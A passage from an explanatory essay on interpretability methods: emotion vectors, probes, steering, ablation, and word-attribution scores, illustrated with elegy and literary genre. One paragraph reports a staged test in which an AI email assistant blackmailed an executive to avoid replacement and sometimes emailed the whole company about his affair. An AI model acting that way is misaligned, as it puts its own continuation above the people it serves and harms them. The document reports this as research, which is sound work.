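The researchers found that things unrelated to emotion could still affect the readings. To reduce this, they recorded activations on dialogues without emotional content, found the directions along which these activations varied most, and removed enough of those directions from the emotion vectors to account for half of that variance. They report similar results without this step and say that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

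Stock phrases are one likely confound. Of the five randomly chosen sad stories that the researchers print, two describe a hollow feeling in the chest, and two of the five nervous ones have a character wiping sweaty palms on their jeans. If Claude uses the same few gestures whenever it writes about an emotion, averaging 1,200 stories will not remove them. The vector could partly measure how Claude writes about sadness, which may differ from how a seventeenth-century elegist wrote about it.

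### What turns the vector on

A researcher can take the dot product of the "sad" vector with each token's output weights to see which tokens the vector makes more or less likely. "Grief", "tears", "lonely", "crying" and "mour", the beginning of "mourning", are among the tokens it promotes most. Exclamation marks and "excited" are among those it makes less likely. The list shows which words the vector promotes in the model's output. A rule for classifying poems would need the words in the input that activate the vector, so this list is not the vocabulary rule for elegy, although it resembles it.

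To test what activates the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages from imaginary users, each describing an emotional situation without naming the emotion. In the sadness message, the user's dog died that morning after fourteen years, and the user doesn't know what to do with his things. The "sad" vector was active just before the model's reply, and the other vectors also tended to match their situations. On its own, this is weak evidence against a vocabulary rule, because the sadness message contains "passed away", which any reasonable list of sad vocabulary would include.

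A harder test uses a set of messages in which a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that activation of the "afraid" vector rose as the dose became life-threatening, while activation of the "calm" vector fell. A list of emotional words could not produce this result, because the messages differed only in the dose.

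In a second version, the user feels great, says the pain has gone and asks for more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, early layers showed no clear difference at the digit. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose despite the cheerful wording, most of all just before the reply. The digit mattered only in combination with the drug's name, and rules about single cues cannot capture that kind of interaction.

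Someone could still write a simple rule for these messages, such as "afraid if the dose exceeds a certain number of milligrams". It would work for Tylenol but not for a break-in or a job interview, two of the situations in the 12 messages. A rule for the whole vector would need an entry for each kind of frightening thing, and nobody has a complete list.

Context also changed the effect of identical words. Two versions of a message said that a ten-year marriage had been going either really well or really badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words. Early layers hardly distinguished the two party descriptions, but in late layers the activation of the "happy" vector differed between them. Negation followed a similar pattern. In early layers, activation at the emotion word was similar whether or not the user was feeling the emotion, but by late layers it had dropped almost to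 zero in the negated version. A vocabulary rule might therefore describe the early layers fairly well but fail for the late ones.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, argues that vocabulary can explain more of this research than it seems to. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. He averaged the vectors of all the words in each story, discarding their order, and built emotion directions from these averages with the same method. The original stories were not available, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model under the same ban on emotion words.

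On topics not used to build the directions, the averages separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for a uniform guess. Barenholtz attributes this to the vocabulary that usually surrounds the emotion word, which remains when the word is banned. The result also held for comments written by people, where discarding every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01.

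So the vectors' success on stories is little evidence of anything deeper than word associations. Barenholtz accepts that his method cannot address the drug doses, where the wording barely changes, or the steering experiments, and he thinks these are the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself. His averages are not a simple rule either, because they assign each word in a large vocabulary 300 numbers with no stated meanings. They also predict the emotion the writer was told to convey, so their accuracy does not measure how closely they match Claude's activations.

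Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found signs of both vocabulary and context in Google's open model Gemma 2 27B. He had Claude write a new set of 205,200 stories and built emotion vectors from Gemma's activations. The main axis along which the emotions varied ran from unpleasant to pleasant. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.48 in the starting vectors, before the network had combined any words, and 0.72 about two thirds of the way through the model. For the intensity of emotions, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67. The words alone therefore carried much of the information about pleasantness but little about intensity.

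Hollowell could not have gotten a word list by reading off the tokens with the highest activation. When a document contained a vector's own emotion word, activation peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. The word may still have had an effect, since attention can carry its influence to later positions. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that do not express a concept.

The rule that the "sad" vector is active when a text involves sadness is short and probably right in most cases, but it has the same defect as "elegy if the poem sincerely mourns someone". A reader has to recognise sadness before applying the rule, and the rule leaves out the cues the network uses to recognise it. The vector's name comes from the instructions for the stories, and nobody has derived it from a rule that the network follows.

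### Steering with emotion vectors

The evidence that the model uses these vectors is much stronger. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude complete a description of how an unspecified man feels. Claude described him as frustrated and defeated without steering, but when they added the "sad" vector, it wrote that he felt "very small and alone", sitting on the floor of an empty room in grey light. Steering raised the probability of the matching emotion word, but this passage conveyed sadness without using that word.

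They also checked whether steering merely brought back the contents of the stories. When they asked the steered model what had just happened, it replied that the conversation had only just started, and it did not invent lost jobs or old letters.

The experiment with the clearest numbers concerned Claude's preferences among 64 activities, from gaining someone's trust to defrauding elderly people. The researchers had Claude choose between the two activities in every pair, then converted its choices into Elo scores, a chess rating that gives each competitor one number based on wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and the fraud 583.

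Activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity's words correlated with the activity's preference score at 0.71, and activation of "hostile" correlated at −0.74. To test whether the vectors affected preference, the researchers steered with one vector at a time on the words of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had been an even choice would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 emotion vectors they tried, the steering effect closely followed the vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

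The "blissful" and "hostile" vectors predicted preferences about equally well throughout the model, but steering with them had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A probe would have found the information in late layers too, where changing it had little effect on what the model chose.

The preference experiment also rules out the explanation that steering changed Claude's choices by favouring words with a particular emotional tone, because Claude answered with the letter A or B, and neither letter has an emotional tone. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Sun and colleagues that emotion steering works partly through word choice. In their account, the tokens that models use to refuse requests have a negative, low-energy tone, so steering towards or away from that tone makes refusals more or less probable.

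It is less clear what the steering changed. When the researchers asked Claude to describe the fraud while steering with "blissful" at a lower strength, Claude called it a "delightful and heartwarming activity". At the strength used in the preference experiment, Claude no longer mentioned fraud and instead described brightening someone's day. Claude may have chosen a steered activity more often because its activations no longer represented the same activity. That is still a causal effect, but it is not quite the same as liking the original activity more.

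Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, report steering the emotional tone of open models from Google and Meta. They listed up to ten English words for each of 26 emotions and looked for the internal features that these words activated. In the Google model, the words activated 8,249 features, about half of all those available to the researchers.

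Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the emotion vectors correspond to something in the model that affects its output, rather than being artefacts of the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues add that this does not show that the model feels anything, and that using model-written stories to obtain the vectors may have limited what they could find.

The result does not apply directly to elegy, because genre belongs to a whole text and the vectors are mostly local. They track the emotion relevant to the words at hand rather than a speaker's mood over time. A traditional elegy often ends in consolation, so activation of the "sad" vector might fall just where the poem is most typical of its genre. Obituaries and blues lyrics would also activate it. A model could use the vector when labelling elegies, but it would have to combine it with a lot of other information.

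### When only part of a probe's direction matters

A direction can have a causal effect even if most of it is irrelevant. In the two-number example, the probe trained on conventional elegies and cheerful poems had the direction (3, 1), which depends mainly on sad words. Ablating this direction from an ordinary elegy leaves (0, 0), and the model no longer labels it an elegy. The label changes only because the direction includes a little of the second number, so a researcher could wrongly conclude from this test that the model relies on sad words.

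Tiwari and colleagues separated the useful and useless parts of a probe. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". A linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break the activations into parts.

One ranking ordered the features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe. A second ordered them by how much a tiny change in each feature would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, well above the 0.6 expected by chance. Still, most of the features closest to the probe were not among those to which the output was most sensitive.

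To ablate a set of features, the researchers subtracted each feature's direction d multiplied by its activation f:

h′ = h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)

Removing 16 features shared by both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't mean it had stopped working.

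In a further comparison, each set contained 16 features and the researchers averaged the results over five runs:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Greatest sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
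| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing features close to the probe's direction shifted the probe's reading about three times as much as removing the shared features did, yet it flipped only half as many answers. It also took away more of the activation vector, 13.9% of its length compared with 5.7%, so greater disruption does not explain why the shared features had more effect on the answers. The top row shows that a probe can still be a good guide. Its weights were misleading on their own but much more useful when the researchers accounted for how active each feature was.

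The difference was smaller when they chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, probe-only features 8.5%, and random features still 1%. The study covers one task and mainly one layer of one model, so the percentages would probably differ for genre.

Of the 90 answers that changed in a sample of 800, 86 went from "True" to "False". The ablation removed something that had been pushing the model towards "True". It did not make the model more honest, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. If an ablation changed the model's label for many elegies to "love poem", the researcher would need to make the same check, because the ablation might have removed a general push towards the word "elegy" rather than anything specific to mourning.

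Removing the probe's entire direction flipped only 18.1% of the answers. The direction separates true from false statements almost perfectly, but the model could make most of the same choices without it.

### Events that a story has not reached

Genres differ in their typical events as well as their language. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models carry information about events they have not yet written. They had four open models write 500 stories each from the instruction "Write a long story". Another language model picked out 23,355 important events and marked whether each involved a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world. An event could have more than one label. For a sample of 30 stories, most of the human annotators accepted 91.9% of the events.

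The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of each event to predict the types of later events. In all four models, the probes did better than predictions based only on how common each type was, for at least the next four events. This result alone does not show that the models plan their plots several steps ahead.

A comparison with predictors based only on the text weakens that reading. Jung and colleagues trained these predictors on a separate model's numerical summaries of the story so far, without the story-writing model's activations. The probes clearly outperformed them only for the next event. A story about a family quarrel will probably contain more events between characters, and anyone who has read the opening can predict that. Better summaries of the text might also remove the advantage for the next event.

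They then steered with the direction from a probe for social events, meaning changes between characters. They set the strength in multiples of how much activations normally vary along that direction. In OLMo 3.1 32B, a strength of 16 raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and steering equally hard in the opposite direction lowered it by 24. At a strength of 32, the share rose by 26 points or fell by 33, but some stories deteriorated. With positive steering at that strength, eight in 100 stories had disruptive repetition and seven contained no events.

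The probes for Gemma 4 31B were the most accurate among the four models and predicted the next social event about as well as OLMo's, but steering Gemma did not work in a small trial. At higher strengths, steering in either direction reduced the share of social events, and many of the stories became incoherent. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the model or their choice of layer and method. Judging by the probes alone, one would have expected Gemma to be at least as easy to steer as OLMo.

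Steering worked in OLMo when the researchers added the direction at every step from the start of the story. This shows that sustained steering can change the mix of events, but not that the activation at the end of one event normally determines the next without steering. The researchers suggest testing that by patching activations at particular points.

### Objections to interventions

An intervention can create activations that no text would produce. Jung and colleagues had to push activations by 16 times their normal variation to control OLMo's stories in both directions. Sofroniew and colleagues set the steering strength in their preference experiment at half the typical length of the residual stream vector. When they steered Claude's reply to a simple greeting with a "sad" vector built from dialogues, the reply included the words "I wish I could felt like I was gone". The reply has the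 intended mood, but its broken grammar suggests that the steering also damaged the model's ability to write correctly.

Weaker steering makes this objection less serious. In a staged test where an AI email assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, an early version of Claude did so 22% of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised that rate and steering with "calm" lowered it, even though the strength never exceeded a tenth of the vector's typical length. When steered most strongly against "calm", the model often emailed the whole company about the executive's affair instead, so even steering this weak did not always have a simple effect.

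Ablation has a similar problem because zero is not always a neutral value. If every poem's vector has a value between 5 and 7 along the direction for verse, setting that value to zero gives the later layers an input they never receive from a poem. Replacing each poem's value with the average, say 6, removes the differences between poems along that direction while keeping the value within the normal range. In the two-number example, setting h₂ to its average across equal numbers of elegies and other poems would make the score zero, which favors neither outcome.

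Side effects are harder to avoid, because directions overlap and later layers combine them. Steering OLMo towards social events also changed the share of events within characters and in the outside world, and even a random direction reduced the share of social events. For elegies, the most awkward side effect would be the one Sun and colleagues propose. The "sad" vector promotes "grief" and "tears", and might well promote "elegy" too. If a researcher added it just before the model named the genre, the label could change even if the model's representation of the poem did not. A better test would add the vector at the poem's own words and have the model answer with an arbitrary letter instead of the genre's name.

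A third difficulty is that the model may have a backup pathway. Suppose the toy model's vector has a third number that is also 1 for elegies, and the score depends on the larger of the two elegy numbers. Ablating either one alone leaves the label unchanged, so a researcher who tried them one at a time would conclude that the model used neither, even though ablating both removes the label.

Real models may well contain such duplicates. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude had separate, nearly perpendicular vectors for the speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion in a conversation. They found another kind for emotions that a situation implies but a speaker does not express. When they steered with this kind of vector for sadness, a character whose grandmother had just died told a friend that he was fine and needed to be alone. Removing the original "sad" vector would leave most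 of these others in place. An ablation therefore has to remove all the relevant information while sparing the rest, and researchers seldom know in advance how many directions that involves.

Patching between two nearly identical texts keeps the activations closer to normal. A researcher could rewrite the last two lines of Goldsmith's poem so that the man dies and the dog recovers, keeping the same number of tokens. If the model labelled one version a mock elegy and the other an elegy, copying activations from one to the other, layer by layer and position by position, would show where the difference could affect the label. The result would apply only to this pair of poems, and the researcher would need many more pairs to find out whether the same places mattered for elegies in general.

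## Scoring the words of a text by their influence

Rewriting the end of Goldsmith's poem and asking the model for a new label tests the effect of the words without access to its activations. Word attribution extends this test to the whole text by giving every word an attribution score for its influence on the model's output. If that output is the model's score for "elegy", a positive attribution score means the word raised it, and a negative one means the word lowered it.

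Influence scores look more like a rule than a probe's accuracy does, because they refer to words a reader can see on the page. But each set of scores describes only one text, and the standard methods often disagree about the scores.

### Four ways to score a cue

The toy network from earlier shows why these methods disagree. Its score for "elegy" over "parody" is g = 4s − 8sb, where s is 1 if a poem has sad words and b is 1 if it has a jaunty metre. A mock elegy with both cues scores −4, and the question is how much of that score comes from the sad words. Most methods compare the poem with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the cues. Here the baseline is a poem with neither cue, which scores 0.

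The most direct method is deletion, which removes one cue and measures the change:

deletion score of cue i = f(x) − f(x without i)

The mock elegy scores −4. Without its sad words it would score 0, so the sad words get an influence of −4 − 0 = −4. With a plain metre it would score 4, so the jaunty metre gets an influence of −4 − 4 = −8. These influences add up to −12, three times the output they should explain, because each deletion removes the whole interaction between the cues.

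Deletion can also miss a cue. Suppose a network's output is 1 if a poem contains "grief" or "mourn" and 0 if it contains neither. In a poem with both words, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero even though the output depends on them.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly:

gradient score of cue i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

For sad words the gradient is 4 − 8b, which is −4 in a jaunty poem. For metre it is −8s, which is −8 in the same poem. The gradient matches deletion here only because g changes at a constant rate when one cue varies and the other stays fixed. With thresholds, the two no longer match. The neuron described earlier, which detects verse about a death, has an input of −0.5 for a prose report of a death. Making the report slightly more like verse leaves the neuron's output at zero, so the gradient is zero, but turning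 the report into a poem raises the output to 0.5.

Gradients take little compute to obtain, since one backward pass through a network gives them for every token at once. Each token enters the network as a vector, so its gradient is a vector too. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common method that measures a token's importance by multiplying its gradient by its vector, number by number.

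Integrated gradients start from the baseline x′ and move in a straight line to the actual input x, averaging the gradient along the way:

score of cue i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

On the line from the plain poem to the mock elegy, s and b both equal t. The gradient for sad words is 4 − 8t, which falls steadily from 4 to −4 and averages 0. The gradient for metre is −8t, which averages −4. Sad words therefore get 0, and the metre gets all of the −4.

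Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The method adds the cues to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each cue makes. If the sad words come first, they raise the score from 0 to 4. If they come after the jaunty metre, they lower it from 0 to −4. Their average is 0. The metre changes nothing when it comes first and lowers the score by 8 when it comes second, so it gets −4. With d cues, the general formula is:

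φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other cues, |S| is the number of cues in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those cues are present. In the example with "grief" and "mourn", each word gets ½, which is better than the zero that deletion gives both words. However, this method takes much more computation than deletion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that an exact calculation covers every subset of the inputs, and a sentence of 30 words has 1,073,741,824 of them. Researchers therefore use approximations, the best known of which are called SHAP.

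| Method | Sad words | Jaunty metre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −4 | −8 | −12 |
| Gradient | −4 | −8 | −12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Shapley values | 0 | −4 | −4 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure slightly different things. Deletion measures the effect of removing the sad words from this poem. A Shapley value measures their average effect over the different orders of adding cues, and for sad words the effects of 4 and −4 average to zero. This zero is misleading in the same way as the best additive rule for this network, which also gave sad words no weight.

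### Choosing what to compare the text with

The scores also change with the baseline. If the baseline is a jaunty poem without sad words, the Shapley values for the same mock elegy are −4 for sad words and 0 for metre. If it is a solemn poem with sad words and a plain metre, the values are 0 and −8. Averaging over all four kinds of poem as baselines gives −1 and −3.

In real text, it isn't obvious what should count as the absence of a word. Deleting a word from a line of verse also damages the metre, so it changes two cues at once. Methods that work on token vectors need a vector to stand for "no word". *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) lists four candidates: zeros, the vector of a token that marks a hidden word, the vector of a token that fills empty space, and the mean of all the token vectors.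 Integrated gradients then pass through points between the chosen baseline and the vector for "grief" that don't correspond to any word.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, which researchers should report alongside the scores. Barez and colleagues add that some methods give different scores when the input changes in a way that has no effect on the model. They still consider attribution useful for debugging and for deciding what to investigate first.

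### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

Using a transformer's attention shares as attribution scores is convenient because the network already computes them. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were debating by 2019 whether attention was enough to explain a model.

The main problem is that an attention share shows how much of a word's value vector the network mixes in, but not what that vector contains. Suppose the last position gives "the" a share of 0.9 and "tomb" a share of 0.1. If their value vectors extend 0.1 and 5 along the direction that raises the score for "elegy", "the" contributes 0.09 and "tomb" contributes 0.5, so "tomb" has more than five times the effect of "the" with a ninth of its attention share. Attention shares also cannot be negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against a label.

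In later layers, the vector at a position no longer represents only the word at that position. The vector at "May" might contain information from "buried", so a large share for "May" could reflect the burial instead. Each layer also has many sets of attention shares, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Attention shares do show where information could have moved, so they are useful for suggesting experiments.

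### Two networks with the same scores

Completely different networks can produce the same Shapley values. Consider a second toy network, h = −4b, which responds to metre and ignores sad words:

| Sad words (s) | Jaunty metre (b) | g = 4s − 8sb | h = −4b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −4 |

Both networks give the mock elegy a score of −4. In h, adding sad words never changes the score, so their Shapley value is 0 and the metre's is −4. The Shapley values for g are the same, and integrated gradients give the same result. These values therefore cannot be used to work out what would happen if the poet removed the sad words, which would raise g's score to 0 but leave h's at −4. Deletion does distinguish the two networks, because it gives the sad words −4 in g and 0 in h.

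Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. It is linear if the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model. For example, g is the sum of 4s and −8sb, and the sad words' Shapley values in those two parts, 4 and −4, add up to the 0 they get in g. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. Deletion and the plain gradient are not complete, as their totals of −12 show.

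One cue is enough to see how completeness causes the trouble. Suppose that two networks respond only to the number of sad words in a poem:

| Number of sad words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Network B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

For a poem with four sad words and a baseline of none, both networks' outputs are 4 higher than at the baseline. Sad words are the only cue, so any complete method must give them a score of 4 in both networks. Yet a fifth sad word would raise A's output and lower B's.

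The theorem needs two assumptions. The set of possible models must include functions that bend, as B does, a condition neural networks easily meet. The question must also be about the model's behaviour near the text, with the baseline far enough away for the function to bend in between. Then, for any behaviour near the text, there is another model that has the same scores but behaves differently there. A test that uses only the scores can't distinguish the two models any better than guessing would.

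So a high score for "grief" does not, without further knowledge of the model, show that more grief would make the label "elegy" more likely, and a low score does not show that the network ignores the word. However, the theorem is a worst-case result. It does not show that attribution fails on every network, and a trained network might bend much less than B. The gradient also remains accurate for very small changes, but this is little help with text, because a poem cannot contain slightly more of the word "grief".

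Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that answer that question. Four runs are enough for the toy network. They also give the size of the interaction between the cues:

g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) = −4 − 4 − 0 + 0 = −8

The same calculation for h gives 0, so this method distinguishes the two networks, which Shapley values could not do. For a real mock elegy, a researcher could write versions with and without the solemn words, each in a bouncing and a plain metre, and compare the model's scores for "elegy". The approach takes much more work when there are many cues to combine.

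### When scores do tell us something

Later work has mostly extended this result. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could label other inputs, beyond what the prediction alone reveals. They prove that SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not when the tree could be of any depth. Gradients are informative for functions with small slopes and little curvature, but not for differentiable functions in general.

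Günther and colleagues' proofs concern data in tables, but the pattern matters for genre. They conjecture that explanations of single predictions can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. If a researcher knew that a network followed a three-question rule about elegies, word scores could help identify the rule. If the researcher knew only that it was a large neural network, the same scores might be compatible with almost any behaviour on other poems. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying extra information with the scores, such as how stable the model's output is when the text changes slightly.

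*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a bleaker theorem, that scores for single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. In the toy network, a score of 4 for sad words, 0 for jaunty metre and −8 for the pair describes the function exactly. But a 30-word sentence has 435 pairs and more than a billion possible groups, so someone has to choose which groups to score.

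Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, blame the properties that researchers require of attribution methods. They show that if a method is complete and linear, and gives zero to inputs that never matter, it must stay close to gradient times input whenever the model is nearly linear. They propose keeping only linearity. In the first version they derive, an input's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other inputs. For the mock elegy, sad words then score 0 in network g, which uses them, and −2 in network h, which ignores them. Dropping completeness alone therefore does not solve the problem.

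### Five genres in single sentences

In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) give the most detailed test of word scores on literary genre. They collected six novels in each of five genres (fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction) and trained language models to write the genre's name when given a single sentence of 20 to 50 words. They trained the models on 320 sentences from each of 25 novels and withheld one novel per genre. A model can do well on new sentences from a book it has trained on by recognising the book, so the withheld novels are the better test.

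They compared two kinds of language model, Google's Flan-T5 in four sizes and Llama 3 8B, with two methods that use word counts. All of them did better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. The largest Flan-T5 model, XL, and Llama did best, classifying over 70% of all test sentences correctly. On the withheld novels they were right only around 50% of the time, so much of what they had learned was specific to particular books.

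The withheld set is small, with 60 sentences from each of five novels, so a low score for horror might only mean that one horror novel is unusual. The novels also date from 1726 to 2003, so a model could sometimes rely on the style of a period instead of genre. Hicke and Mimno acknowledge this but do not consider it a flaw, because genres are often more common in some periods than in others.

Some of Llama's success may come from having memorised the books. Before training the models on genre, the researchers asked them to name the author of each passage. Llama named the right author for 42% of the sentences in the genre collection, and Flan-T5 XL for only four of about 1,800. When given the five genre names to choose from, Flan-T5 XL, still without genre training, picked the right one 44% of the time, and Llama 57%. Flan-T5 XL had therefore learned something about genre that did not depend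 on knowing who wrote the sentence.

The researchers then changed the test sentences and measured how well the trained models classified the withheld novels:

| Change to the sentences | Effect on genre accuracy |
|---|---|
| Removing capital letters or punctuation | almost none, or a slight improvement |
| Hiding proper nouns | a fairly small drop |
| Hiding common function words | a large drop |
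| Hiding the same number of random words | a larger drop, by about 8% for Llama and 0.5% for Flan-T5 XL |
| Shuffling the word order | a large drop, which put Flan-T5 XL below a word-count model |

Deletion experiments on groups of words show that names were not the main cue, and that function words such as "the" and "of" were no more important than other words. Hiding pronouns harmed Flan-T5 XL more than the number of hidden words would suggest. In Llama, pronouns had an unexpectedly small effect and conjunctions an unexpectedly large one, so even two models trained on the same sentences relied on different words.

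The effect of word order is evidence against a word-count rule. A word-count model gives a sentence and its shuffled version the same label, so it could not match a network whose labels change when the words are shuffled. It could still match the network on ordinary sentences, and a rule for ordinary texts only has to cover those. Shuffled sentences were also unlike anything in the training set, which may explain part of the effect. Shuffling did little harm to the classifiers that Sarfati and colleagues trained to tell novels apart.

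### Rare names and the word "the"

Hicke and Mimno next used Flan-T5 XL to calculate approximate Shapley values for every word in the test sentences. The words with the highest average scores were mainly proper nouns and other uncommon words, while those with the highest total scores were the most frequent words, such as "the", "of" and "and". They concluded that the values gave no clearly interpretable information about style.

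The same scores can produce both rankings. Suppose a character's name occurs once and scores 0.9, while "the" occurs 5,000 times with an average score of 0.01. The name ranks higher by average (0.9 against 0.01), but "the" ranks higher by total (50 against 0.9). Neither ranking identifies a cue that would help with a new book, because the name will probably not appear in it and "the" appears in every genre. Pronouns were the most common kind of function word in the ranking by total, but this may only reflect how often writers use them.

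Flan-T5 has one part that processes the text and another that writes the answer, so the researchers could also measure the attention from each genre name to each word of the passage. Rare words again ranked highest by average and common words by total. The researchers then analysed these scores with a statistical method that finds the words most typical of one collection compared with another. For mystery, the list included "murder", "case" and "Holmes", but also "to" and "it". For fantasy, it included "Alice" and exclamation marks. Function words made up 23.7% of the most distinctive tokens for genres and punctuation made up 12%, even though removing punctuation had hardly affected the models' accuracy.

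They also compared the attention from the genre name to the text in right and wrong answers. The attended word most typical of right answers was "the". In wrong answers, more attention went to capitalised words, many of them probably the first words of sentences. The researchers suggest that the model may direct attention there when it is uncertain. If so, attention partly reflects something other than the influence of the words.

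A last experiment tested whether genres differ in how they use words as well as in which words they use. The researchers averaged Flan-T5's vectors for each word in each genre, then measured how far these averages were from the average across all genres. They did the same for 27 authors in a separate collection. Authors who used words in more distinctive ways were easier for the model to identify, with a correlation of −0.57 between accuracy and similarity to the average. The researchers found no significant correlation for genres, but they could easily have missed a real effect, because with only five genres a correlation has to reach about 0.88 in size to count as significant.

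### Keywords that survive retraining

The best evidence that word scores can describe genre sensibly comes from an older study of web pages, *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021), which used 38,760 documents from the eight main registers of the CORE collection. The researchers trained a classifier from the multilingual language model XLM-R and used integrated gradients to score the words of documents the classifier had not been trained on. They kept the 20 highest-scoring words in each document that it classified correctly, then averaged each word's scores within each register.

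They repeated the whole process 100 times with new random divisions of the data, and accepted a keyword only if it appeared in more than 60% of the runs. Seven of the eight registers produced stable keywords:

| Register | Some of the highest-scoring keywords |
|---|---|
| Interactive discussion | question, faq, forum, answer |
| How-to | how, recipe, tips |
| Narrative | newswire, reddit, afp |
| Informational description | abstract, geoscience, faqs |
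| Informational persuasion | description, publishers, isbn |
| Lyrical | lyrics, music, poem |
| Opinion | psalms, weblog, review |

No word for spoken text passed the test. The classifiers were also worst at that register, with an average F1 score of 0.26, compared with 0.83 for lyrical text. Their performance on spoken text also varied widely between runs. On average, 82 of a register's top 100 keywords were not in the top 100 for any other register.

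The repetition matters because words that often occur together can replace each other as evidence for a genre. Pages with "forum" often have "thread" and "replies" too, and one classifier may rely mostly on "forum" while another relies on "thread". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model with a different random seed changed its most important input, according to SHAP, in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over many models makes the scores stable, but inputs that can replace each other then tie. The keywords of Rönnqvist and colleagues therefore describe what 100 classifiers had in common and may not describe any one of them well.

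The difference between this success and the results for novels probably has several causes. Web pages often contain the name of their register, such as "forum" or "recipe", whereas a sentence from a horror novel seldom contains the word "horror". The web documents were also much longer than single sentences, and there were far more of them. Finally, Rönnqvist and colleagues filtered out rare and unstable words, while Hicke and Mimno ranked every word.

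### Why a list of keywords is not a rule

A list of keywords summarises evidence about what influenced a classifier, but it leaves out most of what a rule needs to assign a label to a new text. It does not specify how many keywords a page needs, which words count against a label, or what to do when keywords for two registers appear together. "Faq", for instance, is a stable keyword for both interactive discussion and informational description.

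The problem is clearest in the how-to list, which includes the word "to". This word passed the stability test in all 100 runs, but nearly every English web page contains it, so a rule based on its presence would label almost everything as instructions. "To" probably scores highly in how-to pages because it often follows "how" there, but the list leaves out the neighbouring words that its influence depends on.

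The scores also leave out the classifier's mistakes, because Rönnqvist and colleagues used only pages that it had labelled correctly. That choice makes sense for describing a register. But if "recipe" led the classifier to label restaurant reviews as instructions, those errors would not lower the word's score. The researchers point out that the same method could be applied to wrong predictions.

Some keywords probably reflect the collection more than the register. "Psalms" had the highest score for opinion, most likely because CORE includes religious blogs and sermons in that category. Someone applying the list to other web pages would not expect "psalms" to indicate opinion.

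Someone could turn the keywords into a rule, for example "interactive discussion if the page contains at least three of these ten words". They would then have to measure its fidelity to a classifier on new pages. Such a rule might do quite well for forums and song lyrics, but the researchers did not test one, and their word scores do not measure a rule's fidelity.

### Scoring words in large language models

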